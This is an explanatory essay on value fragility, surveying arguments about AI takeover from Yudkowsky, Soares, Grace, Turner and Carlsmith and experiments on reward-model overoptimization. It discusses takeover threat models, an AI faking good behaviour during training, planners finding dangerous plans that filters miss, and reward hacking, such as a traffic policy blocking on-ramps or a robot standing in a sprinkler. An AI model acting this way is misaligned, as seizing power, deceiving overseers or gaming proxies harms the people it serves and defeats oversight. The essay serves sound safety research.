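Few people who argue about value fragility say which kind of closeness they mean, but their examples and assumptions usually make it clear. Some arguments hold for one measure but don't apply to another. Several disagreements are about how far an optimizer would move the world from the situations that developers can test.

### Drives that fit the training data

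Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would wipe out humanity if developers built it with anything like current methods. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reduces their central argument to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
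2. What such an AI most wants is a world that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and then optimize hard for what it wants.
4. So a superintelligence of this kind would take over and make a world that people would find basically worthless.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and people ended up wanting sex and sweet food, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time. Once people could make condoms and ice cream, they could satisfy the same desires without leaving more descendants.

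This differs from Yudkowsky's older example, in which an AI has every human value except boredom. He has said that the book "does not go very hard" on that kind of example because he thinks present technology is too poor to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI to get some terms of the utility function roughly right on the training distribution, but he expects the maximum of those terms outside that distribution to be far from where the developers hoped. So he accepts that the typical-case error may be small, at least for some terms, but predicts a large error under optimization.

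Cross and colleagues proved that the two can go together however strict the test is, but not that training tends to combine them. The analogy with evolution is evidence about whether it does. People came to enjoy sweetness for its own sake although it had been useful only as a guide to calories, which resembles the error that Marklund and colleagues studied. But evolution is a single case, and not a clear one. By natural selection's standard, humans have done fairly well so far, with a population of eight billion, although they have had far fewer options than a superintelligence would. Carlsmith adds that developers can look for desires in an AI that would later misfire, whereas nobody tested early humans for such desires.

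In their fifth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would never have enough. Among many complicated preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI can always satisfy that preference slightly better with a little more matter and energy.

An open-ended preference doesn't exclude people by itself, though. Suppose an AI divides all available resources between people's flourishing, which gets a share h, and its own project, which gets the rest, p. If it maximizes V = h + 1.01p, every unit of resources adds slightly more to V when it goes to the project, so people get nothing. If it maximizes V = 0.1·√h + √p, the first resources that go to people count for far more than later ones, so people get about 1%, even though V would always rise with more resources. The second premise therefore requires either that the AI doesn't care about people at all or that every unit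 of resources adds more value when it goes to something else the AI wants. Drives that have nothing to do with people would have this effect, but a tangle of drives that included some rough concern for people might not.

Whether the AI tries to take over also depends on how close its values are to human values. If value is fragile, an AI with slightly different values might find a future run by people almost worthless, just as people might find one run by the AI. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the AI has no reluctance about the methods. If it values a human-run future at 0.01, it gains by trying whenever its chance of success exceeds 1%, but if it values that future at 0.99, the chance has to exceed 99%. When success is practically certain, even a tiny difference in values is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

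Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI. On that assumption, he notes, even an AI with perfect long-term goals would take over, though people might like what it did afterwards. The fragility of value then matters only for how good the world is after the takeover.

### Learned values and generated faces

Grace replies in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) that Yudkowsky's examples all leave a value out. She also doubts that an AI would take over quickly and keep its initial values for ever. She compares forgetting to say that consciousness is good with forgetting to say that faces have nostrils. Someone describing a face might leave out the nostrils, but a machine that has learned from many pictures produces faces that have them. If learned values are wrong in some milder way than leaving a value out, she thinks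 the result might be a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

If the uniform error is small, the 2ε bound shows that Grace is right. But generated faces are evidence about typical-case error, because the generator draws from an approximation of its training pictures and its output shows what it has learned about typical faces. Grace's claim is also about typical-case error, since she says that learned faces would, most of the time, meet her standard for being very face-like.

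She returned to the comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), and Soares replied that the proper test is to ask for the most face-like image possible. One critic objected that nobody uses image generators that way. These systems turn random numbers into pictures, and the most probable random numbers produce an ordinary face. Someone who sided with Soares answered that the counterpart of V is the classifier, the part that scores how face-like a picture is. Adjusting a picture only to raise a classifier's score tends to produce noise and strange patterns. Carlsmith sees the same ambiguity with cats. When he asked for the most cat-like image, he got quite reasonable pictures, but he leans towards a different test, which is to search for the picture that a network scores highest.

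Both sides describe image models correctly. Grace's faces come from something close to D, where r is about 1, and the faces in Soares's test would come from a maximizer. Some image generators fall between the two. They combine a model of typical pictures with a classifier's score, so the score steers the result while the model keeps it plausible. Like a quantilizer, this works because a small r keeps the error from growing much.

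It also has the same drawback. Soares's defender predicted that this method would struggle to make good faces if the model of typical pictures had not been trained on any, and added that most good futures would look strange to us. The critic answered that people seem able to plan for strange futures, and that a planner can keep learning from its own plans. So the comparison with faces supports some optimism about AIs that imitate people or select mildly, but it provides almost no evidence about a maximizer.

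Grace's other doubt is about time. If an AI becomes part of the world's systems without taking them over, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether their corrections keep pace with its growing influence. This is a fair point, but it helps less if things go wrong suddenly. In the million-plans example, overseers who checked once per doubling of optimizing power could see an excellent result at one check and a disaster at the next.

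Correction is harder still if the AI hides what it wants. One commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that an AI could behave well in training just to be left alone later. Training would then no longer keep its values near the right ones, and they could be completely wrong. Typical-case tests would measure how well the AI pretends to have the right values.

Other commenters disagreed about what would settle the question. One predicted that, with richer data, a network's concept of a tree would come close to the human concept, but didn't claim to be able to verify this. Another replied that unverified predictions are useless for safety, and compared relying on them to designing the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones without running a simulation. Cross and colleagues' results support the demand for verification and show that ordinary tests can't meet it, though an unverified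 prediction may still be true.

### Fragile to which changes?

The AI researcher Alex Turner reviewed Grace's essay and the discussion below it, and concluded that people were debating an under-specified claim. In his view, value fragility is how much the worth of the final outcome changes when the motives of those who shape the future change a little. Assessing it requires specifying which changes to consider and what process leads from motives to outcomes. Even if two people agree about how far the AIs' values are from ours, the one who pictures a single maximizer taking over at once will call value fragile, and the one who pictures many AIs under gradual correction won't.

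The theorems support this. The V in the million-plan example is ruinous if a maximizer uses it but nearly harmless if a quantilizer does. A maximizer can tolerate a small error on every plan, but it may lose almost everything if there is a large error on one.

Turner also separates two claims that Yudkowsky's slogan joins. The first is that if nothing that steers the future shares human values, nothing will optimize the future for them, which is hard to deny and isn't specific to AI. The second is that such a future would contain almost nothing of worth. This requires a further argument that a decent world takes resources and that most other goals would be better served by using those resources differently.

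One of the commenters whom Turner criticized preferred to leave the process out. The commenter argued that we should ask under which measure of distance values are fragile, and let each scenario determine the relevant measure. In the commenter's toy model, true value falls from its peak faster in some directions than in others. For example, suppose U = 1 − 10a² − 0.1b², where a and b say how far the world is from the best state in two respects. An error in V that shifts the optimizer's choice by 0.3 in the first respect lowers U by 0.9, while the same shift in the second lowers it by only 0.009. If something outside the optimizer's control keeps a at zero, even a V that is badly wrong about a does no harm.

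The commenter conceded that the model has many problems. The most serious one for this debate is that it describes U only near its peak, whereas Yudkowsky expects an AI with slightly wrong values to end up far from the peak.

### Agents that don't try to fool themselves

In essays from 2022, Turner questioned the idea that an agent with imperfect values will seek out the situations in which those values go most wrong. He imagines a mother who can give her child one of two motives. A child who wants to do whatever the mother would judge to be hard work has a reason to look for ways to fool her. A child who wants to work hard may have judgment that is just as easy to fool, but has no wish to fool it.

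The second child picks from a few plans that come to mind partly because of what the child values, instead of comparing the V of every conceivable plan. Such an agent isn't an optimizer in Cross and colleagues' sense, because nothing pushes the probability of reaching V's maximum towards 1, so the catastrophes they describe don't follow. But showing that the agent is safe would require a limit on r, and Turner's argument doesn't supply one.

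The argument also covers only some errors. An agent has reason to be wary of a plan that merely looks good to it, because the plan is bad by the agent's own standard. But Yudkowsky's mind without boredom knows exactly what the endless replay is like and wants it anyway, so being careful not to deceive itself would only make it better at pursuing the wrong values.

Someone who questioned Carlsmith after a talk made the related point that two people may agree about nearly everything in ordinary life yet disagree strongly once each searches hard for the best thing to do.

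### Differences between people

Extremal Goodhart applies to humans with slightly different values as much as to machines. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says some of his friends would be happy with the endless replay or with perfect experiences inside a machine, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Carlsmith concludes that if they still held these views after reflection, they would be roughly equivalent to paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's perspective.

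The circle of people you could trust with the future keeps shrinking. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters could disagree about which pleasure is best. Your own values might shift slightly after you read a book or fall in love, so in the extreme case you could trust only yourself, and only at this moment.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track before splitting toward opposite ends of a region. The systems agree about stealing and charity because people fitted all of them to the same familiar cases. This is typical-case closeness, and the theorems show that it does not determine what happens far from those cases.

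Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a refutation of fragility, since AIs may differ from people far more than people differ from one another. But anyone who fears slightly wrong AIs and not slightly different humans has to explain what limits the differences between humans in extreme situations. Similar bodies, genes and upbringings would explain why people agree about familiar cases, but they don't show that the uniform error between two people is small. If somebody did find what limits these differences, the next question would be whether training could give the same thing to a machine.

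People with different values already live together without disaster. Two neighbours who are complete egoists each want good things only for themselves, so their goals are about as opposed as goals can be. They are safe from each other because neither can rearrange the world alone. Carlsmith therefore suggests that alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. In the terms used here, laws, rivals and limited means keep everyone's r small.

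He warns against taking too much comfort in this. A world shared by several AIs, some that want staples and some that want thumbtacks, is not obviously much better than a world of paperclips. People would still need enough power to protect themselves.

One reader objected that if every newcomer with different values made things worse for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, which seems wrong. The theorems suggest, as a partial answer, that newcomers with little power barely change which situations come about, so their different values do little harm. This would not apply to a newcomer who could remake the world.

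### How hard would anyone optimize?

Carlsmith also doubts that future agents will optimize as hard as the argument requires. He points out that a paperclip maximizer combines several traits that need not go together. It has only one value, cares only about outcomes, cares equally about every future time, and values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. A different kind of agent might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the universe and have little reason to fight for the rest.

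He adds that paperclips are a misleading example, because they are so far from human values that even mild optimization for them would leave out nearly everything people care about. He instead considers an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard this AI would have to optimize, and in what circumstances, before it behaved very differently from one with the right concepts.

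The bound for limited optimizers makes this more exact. It is still informative at an r of 100 if the typical-case error is 0.001, but it is already useless at an r of 2 if the error is 0.5, as it might be for paperclips. So how much optimization counts as extreme depends on how wrong the values are.

Mild choices can also add up to strong optimization, as they did with the twenty switches. If an agent makes its preferred action only 1% more likely each time, a sequence of a thousand such actions becomes about 21,000 times as likely as usual, unless someone corrects the agent along the way.

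### Systems that only have to refuse

Carlsmith wrote his 2025 essay shortly before joining the AI developer Anthropic, and said he was speaking only for himself. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a roughly worthless world. He also thinks current methods are likely to produce values that aren't exactly right. But he denies that developers have to build AIs with goals we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. He thinks they should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power or to resist being shut down.

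The motives that matter for this concern actions, not long-run outcomes. An honest person won't lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. They use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest options and choosing among the rest on other grounds, rather than trying to minimize the number of lies in the world or even the number they tell.

Carlsmith imagines an AI with a slightly different concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI may still be safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares this with the difference between recognizing an unfamiliar cat and drawing the most cat-like image possible, and expects recognition to tolerate more error. He also notes that nobody has given a developed argument for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility (roughly,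 an AI's acceptance of correction). Such an argument would have to show that an AI with slightly different criteria for decisions, but the same behaviour in training, would probably make a catastrophic grab for power.

This proposal still places a requirement on O, because the error must be small in the dangerous situations the AI will face. The requirement is weaker than the one a maximizer's goal would have to meet, because many errors are nuisances that people can survive, such as refusing too much or behaving oddly without seeking power.

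The best reply is a problem that alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If an AI plans hard for a long-term result and a filter blocks some of its plans, it will look for the best plan the filter misses. Suppose 10,000 of a million plans involve seizing power, and each of these serves the AI's task better than any harmless plan. A filter blocks 99.9% of the dangerous plans and none of the harmless ones. About ten dangerous plans get through, and a planner that takes the highest-scoring plan left will choose one of them every time. The filter fails because the best remaining plans are the dangerous ones it missed, even though nothing is maximizing honesty or obedience directly. If the planner instead picked at random from the top 1% of the remaining plans, it would choose a dangerous one only about 0.1% of the time.

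Carlsmith concedes that this is a real difficulty, and that it would apply even to an AI with ideal human ethics if the AI had enough ways to take over. A stronger aversion to forbidden actions helps, but if it is too strong, the AI worries so much about breaking rules that it is of little use. His main answer is that developers can also limit what the AI is able to do, so that it has fewer dangerous plans available. If the filter misses each dangerous plan with a probability of one in a thousand, it has a 90% chance of blocking all of them when there are 100, but only about a 0.005% chance when there are 10,000.

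One commenter replied that a corrigible agent was originally supposed to have no such conflict between its goals and its restraints. The commenter would rather make keeping people in control the aim of the AI's planning. The AI would then no longer work against the filter, but it would be optimizing for its concept of keeping people in control, so errors in that concept would matter as errors in V do.

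Pessimists and critics also disagree about how much dangerous situations differ from tested ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. If those situations never occur in D, r has no finite value and typical-case tests guarantee nothing.

Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, test it at that fixed level, and then give it more to do. They could also keep training it on its real work. In the limiting case, people check a random sample of that work and the AI can't tell which parts they will check, so D and O are the same and r is 1. People would have to judge work that may be better than their own, probably with help from other AIs. The approach also fails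 if the AI fakes good behaviour in the earlier tests. Even with these plans, Carlsmith calls the prospect of relying on AIs with strange drives "extremely scary", and wants early systems to help find a safer way of building later ones.

### When more resources stop mattering

The pessimists' second premise was about the shape of the AI's values, but the shape of true value matters just as much. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask how hard it would be, even without an AI takeover, to reach a future with most of the value it could have had. They conclude that such futures are a narrow target. Much depends on whether true value keeps growing in proportion to resources or levels off.

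If true value keeps growing with resources, a flourishing civilization around one star captures about a hundred-billionth of the value the galaxy could hold, since the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars. Almost all the value then depends on what happens to the other stars, and on whether their resources go to the best use or just a good one. If true value levels off early, the same civilization may already have achieved most of what matters.

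The example of the AI that divides resources between people's flourishing (h) and its own project (p) shows how the two shapes interact. The table compares a true value that equals h with one that reaches its maximum when h is 1% and stays there.

| The AI's values | People's share | True value if it grows with resources | True value if it levels off at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + 1.01p | 0% | 0 | 0 |
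| 0.1·√h + √p | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| √h + √p | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, a pessimist and a critic could agree about exactly what the AI will do and still disagree about whether it is a disaster, because the pessimist would say that 99% of the value is lost and the critic that only 1% is. Grace's utopia, which is wondrous but not the best possible, is probably a good outcome if value levels off, but it could be worth a small fraction of the best if value keeps growing.

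The top row shows that it isn't enough for true value to level off. People need only 1% of the resources, but the AI gives them nothing because its own values don't level off. Carlsmith wonders whether developers could give AIs values that level off too, if such values make humans safer for one another. The lower two rows suggest that this would help, provided the AI cares about people.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the possibility that the value of a future is more like a product of several factors than a sum. If ten factors matter and a future achieves 90% of each, it gets about 35% of the possible value. If it achieves half of each, it gets about 0.1%. This would make value fragile even though every error is one of degree, the kind Grace expects from learned values.

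Levelling off does not always make value robust either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it depends on whether good and bad things count separately. Suppose that good things can add at most 1 to a future's value, however many there are, while each 1% of resources spent on causing suffering subtracts 1. A future that spends 99% of its resources well and 1% on suffering is then worth at most 0.

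## Controlled experiments: optimizing against a learned score

Grace's faces involve almost no optimization, and Soares's most face-like image involves as much as possible. To see what happens in between, researchers can choose the true standard themselves, train a system to imitate it, and score everything the optimizer does by both U and V.

### A model in place of people

Judging true value at every stage of training would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. They call it the gold model, and its score plays the part of U. The experiment has four steps:

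1. A language model, called the policy, writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these comparisons to predict the gold model's choices. Its score is V.
3. An optimizer pushes the policy towards answers that the proxy scores highly.
4. The gold model scores the answers as the pressure rises, but its scores never influence the policy.

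Comparisons held back from the proxy's training show how well the proxy judges the unoptimized policy's answers. This approximately measures typical-case error. After optimization, the average V of the policy's answers minus their average U gives a lower bound on the error under optimization, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The experiments can't measure uniform error, since nobody can score every possible answer.

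Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. But the gold model is itself a network trained on human ratings, and the experiment does not measure any difference between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the proxy and the gold model share mistakes that a person would not make, the experiments understate how far a learned score departs from human judgment.

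### True score rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), proxies with 3 million to 3 billion, and policies that mostly had 1.2 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 90,000 comparisons and held back another 10,000. They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

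With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original policy, and set the original policy's average gold score to 0. These curves fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the damage that accumulates later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. It still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

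In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is four times β, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, or an n of about 150. If α is six times β, it comes at a KL divergence of 9, or an n of about 22,000. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore greatly extend the range in which optimization helps.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. Under reinforcement learning, α was the same for every proxy size, so larger proxies did better only because optimizing against them did damage more slowly. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more training data also raised the gold scores and reduced their decline. With fewer comparisons, the proxies performed barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times gave no benefit.

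Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster.

They had also guessed that two proxies with equal loss on the held-back comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. The gold scores at n = 1,000 weakly supported this guess, so a smaller typical-case error went with a better outcome here. This is expected at this level of optimization, because best-of-n sampling can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before.

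The gold score could not have fallen as the proxy score rose if the proxy's errors had been bell-shaped and independent of true value. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training answers but is not true of much longer ones.

### Later work on the same curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same decline in methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the decline doesn't require an explicit V that anyone could inspect. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates, as judged by the language model GPT-4, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. A curve quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape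 remains uncertain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that a proxy could deliver grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to the logarithm itself and 57.1% for growth in proportion to the number of comparisons. The first two results are too close to tell which formula is right. The pattern held when they flipped about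 a third of the preferences at random, as noisy human raters might.

If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), a dataset 500 times as large would raise it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified model, in which the gold scores of different answers are independent and bell-shaped with a standard deviation of σ. No policy that learns about the answers only from M comparisons, and keeps its KL divergence within K, can raise the average gold score by more than

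σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL divergence of about ln(pM), then, further optimization has nothing left to gain, because the data contain no more information about which answers are best. They suggest raising the divergence budget only as fast as this logarithm grows. The theorem says how much a developer can gain, but it doesn't say how much harm follows from going further. The study also varied the amount of data without reporting each proxy's held-out accuracy, so it bears on typical-case error only indirectly.

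Retraining the proxy on the optimized policy's answers brings D closer to O. Assuming for simplicity that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, each with a fresh proxy, raises the final gold score by β · d · ln k. This supports Grace's hope that people could keep correcting an AI, but the returns diminish, since going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) adds that average scores on a held-out set miss disagreements between proxy and gold model among the highest-scoring answers, which affect the policy most. It therefore compares the whole distributions of scores.

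### Closeness as an angle

In very small simulated worlds, researchers can write down U exactly, so they don't need a gold model. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use grids, random networks of states, and trees. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. They measure closeness by the angle between U and V, after removing the parts that can't affect how policies rank. If the angle is zero, U and V rank all policies the same way. The angle is one of the STARC distances that Skalse and colleagues defined.

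This picture also explains why true value falls. An optimizer moves through the solid in the direction of V, which also raises U if the angle between V and U is less than 90°. When it reaches a wall, it has to slide along the wall in whichever direction still raises V, and that direction may lower U.

Karwowski and colleagues made each V by mixing the true reward with another random one in varying proportions. True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments. In another set of random environments, larger angles went with larger falls, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle explained about 8% of the variation. Even at 90°, the fitted line predicts an average fall of only about 3% of the range between the worst and best policies. True value also tended to peak later with closer proxies.

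The angle treats all states and actions alike, including those an optimizer would never visit, so of the three measures, it most resembles typical-case error. It predicted the outcome in the expected direction, but poorly. Mixing in a random reward spreads the error over many states, so a small angle here never comes with a single large mistake like the worthless plan among the million.

They also derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose the angle between U and V is at most θ, and the optimizer's next step makes an angle φ with V. The step can't lower U as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. V rises along the step at cos φ times its fastest possible rate, so the optimizer should stop when cos φ drops below sin θ. With a θ of 10°, it stops once V rises at less than 17% of the fastest rate, and with a θ of 30°, at less than 50%.

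In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true value. It also gave up potential gains, because it stops as soon as any U within the angle θ might decline, even if the actual U would have kept rising. The average amount of true value given up ranged from about 10% in the random networks to about 44% in a grid with a cliff. The amount varied widely, and half the runs in the random networks gave up 0.1% or less. The rule is guaranteed to prevent falls only if the upper limit on θ is correct. If a developer underestimates the angle, true value may fall as much as it would without the rule.

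### Closeness as correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a score that correlates with the goal there. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together among human drivers. The paper therefore measures closeness as the correlation ρ between V and U over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as a simulated human driver. It defines reward hacking as the case where optimizing V leaves true value lower than under the reference policy.

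Let D be the distribution of states and actions under the reference policy and O the distribution under the optimized one. They prove that

gain in U / σ_U ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in V / σ_V − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where the gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of U and V under D. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far O has moved from D:

χ² = Σₓ O(x)² / D(x) − 1

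The proof shifts and rescales U and V to u and v, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under D. The difference v − ρ·u then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from D to O can raise the average of this difference by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ². The gain in v therefore exceeds ρ times the gain in u by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

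Like the bound with r, this bound combines a typical-case measure with a limit on how far the optimizer goes. But χ² is an average and never exceeds r − 1, so it can stay small even if the optimizer makes a few situations far more likely. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has a χ² of 99. If V is normally distributed, it raises V by 2.67 standard deviations on average. With a ρ of 0.99, the bound guarantees that U rises by at least 1.27 of its own standard deviations. With a ρ of 0.9, it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

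Among the million plans, the correlation between V and U is about 0.99999, but a maximizer has a χ² of nearly a million. The bound then allows U to fall by 1.73 standard deviations, from an average of 0.45 to 0. U falls by exactly that much, so no better general bound of this form is possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings, each with a flawed V:

- In the traffic simulation, V is average speed and U is commute time.
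- In a simulated pandemic, V leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, V puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
- In a language-model task, V is a small reward model and U a larger one.
- In a small grid world, a robot has to water tomatoes but also earns V by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants look watered.

In all five settings, V and U were positively correlated under the reference policy, but unlimited optimization of V made true value far worse. The traffic policy, for instance, had its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed quickly while the cars on the ramps stood still.

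The table gives median true scores over five runs (higher is better). In the two columns with a limit, training penalized divergence from the reference policy. One penalty used the KL divergence between the policies' actions, as is usual in RLHF, and the other used the χ² divergence between the states and actions the policies visit.

| Setting | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on U |
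|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The usual limit on actions brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly too little insulin each time takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The example with twenty railway switches showed the same effect. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two kinds of limit are the same, apart from the choice between KL and χ².

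These results overstate what a developer could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, and finding that strength requires access to U. Their definition of closeness requires only a positive correlation, so the collapses show that a positive correlation isn't enough, but not how a proxy with a very high correlation would have done. In these experiments, typical-case closeness was of little use for predicting the outcome without a limit and much more useful with one. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the language model on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

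### Does held-out accuracy predict the outcome?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way people do. Several studies have compared accuracy with what happens after optimization, and their findings differ.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of different quality, and how well accuracy predicted performance depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that accuracy does predict performance. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on this benchmark strongly predicted the results of best-of-n sampling. RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models.

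The bound with r suggests a reason for the difference. Best-of-n sampling makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is under the original policy, whereas reinforcement learning has no such cap. Benchmarks may also test reward models on unrepresentative answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that in RLHF a reward model scores only what the current policy writes, while benchmarks take their answers from elsewhere. A benchmark's D may therefore differ from the policy's even before any optimization.

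Some reward models are language models that write a verdict, either after reasoning about it or straight away. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), judges that reason first consistently do better on validation tasks, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy is optimizing against them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares the two kinds in eight matched settings, using a gold model and Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses. In seven settings, the judges that answered straight away led to a higher peak rating. In the eighth, the smallest policy reached 1048 with a reasoning judge and 1013 with the other. The paper concludes that higher accuracy on familiar examples doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect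 of accuracy.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* why counting all of V's errors equally is a poor guide to the trained policy's quality. They study a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the policy shifts probability towards answers that score above its current average, and shifts it faster for answers it already gives often. If V underrates a mediocre answer, the error can help, because the policy might otherwise settle on that answer for a very long time instead of finding a better one. If V gives an answer a wrong score that is below the policy's average V at the start of training, the policy generally doesn't shift probability towards that answer, so the error usually does no harm unless the answer is in fact the best one. Shang and colleagues therefore built versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These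 typically predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Another way to improve the test is to estimate in advance which answers the optimizer will favour. *CriticHack* (2026) does this for reward models that judge robots from images, using the same formula for the best policy under a KL penalty as Kwa and colleagues. Its results show that a reward model can be accurate overall and still fail on the outcomes that optimization amplifies. Reweighting samples from D can therefore be useful at moderate optimization pressure, before the optimizer reaches outcomes too rare to sample.

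### How hard the experiments push

Recent experiments with reinforcement learning show the decline in more realistic tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy to answer medical questions, using a score based on a checklist of criteria as V. On a different medical benchmark, the true score and V rose together until about step 240, when the true score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, V had reached 72%, the gap between the two had widened from 29 to 44 points, and the true score had fallen to about 28%. On a science task, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. The experiment measures error under optimization, and the large gap shows that this error was never small on the different medical benchmark.

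*Better Call Reward* (2026) uses correct answers to legal questions as the true standard, rather than a gold model. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, V rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After all 476 steps, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training, and the answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. V and U were almost uncorrelated during training, so V was a bad proxy, and the result is little evidence of what happens with a close one.

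The paper's logged KL divergence was only 0.007 at step 45. If this were the divergence between whole answers, the probability of any event, such as answering correctly, could differ by at most about 6 percentage points from its value under the original policy. The logged figure probably measures something narrower, such as the divergence per token, and can't be compared with the values of up to 10 in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

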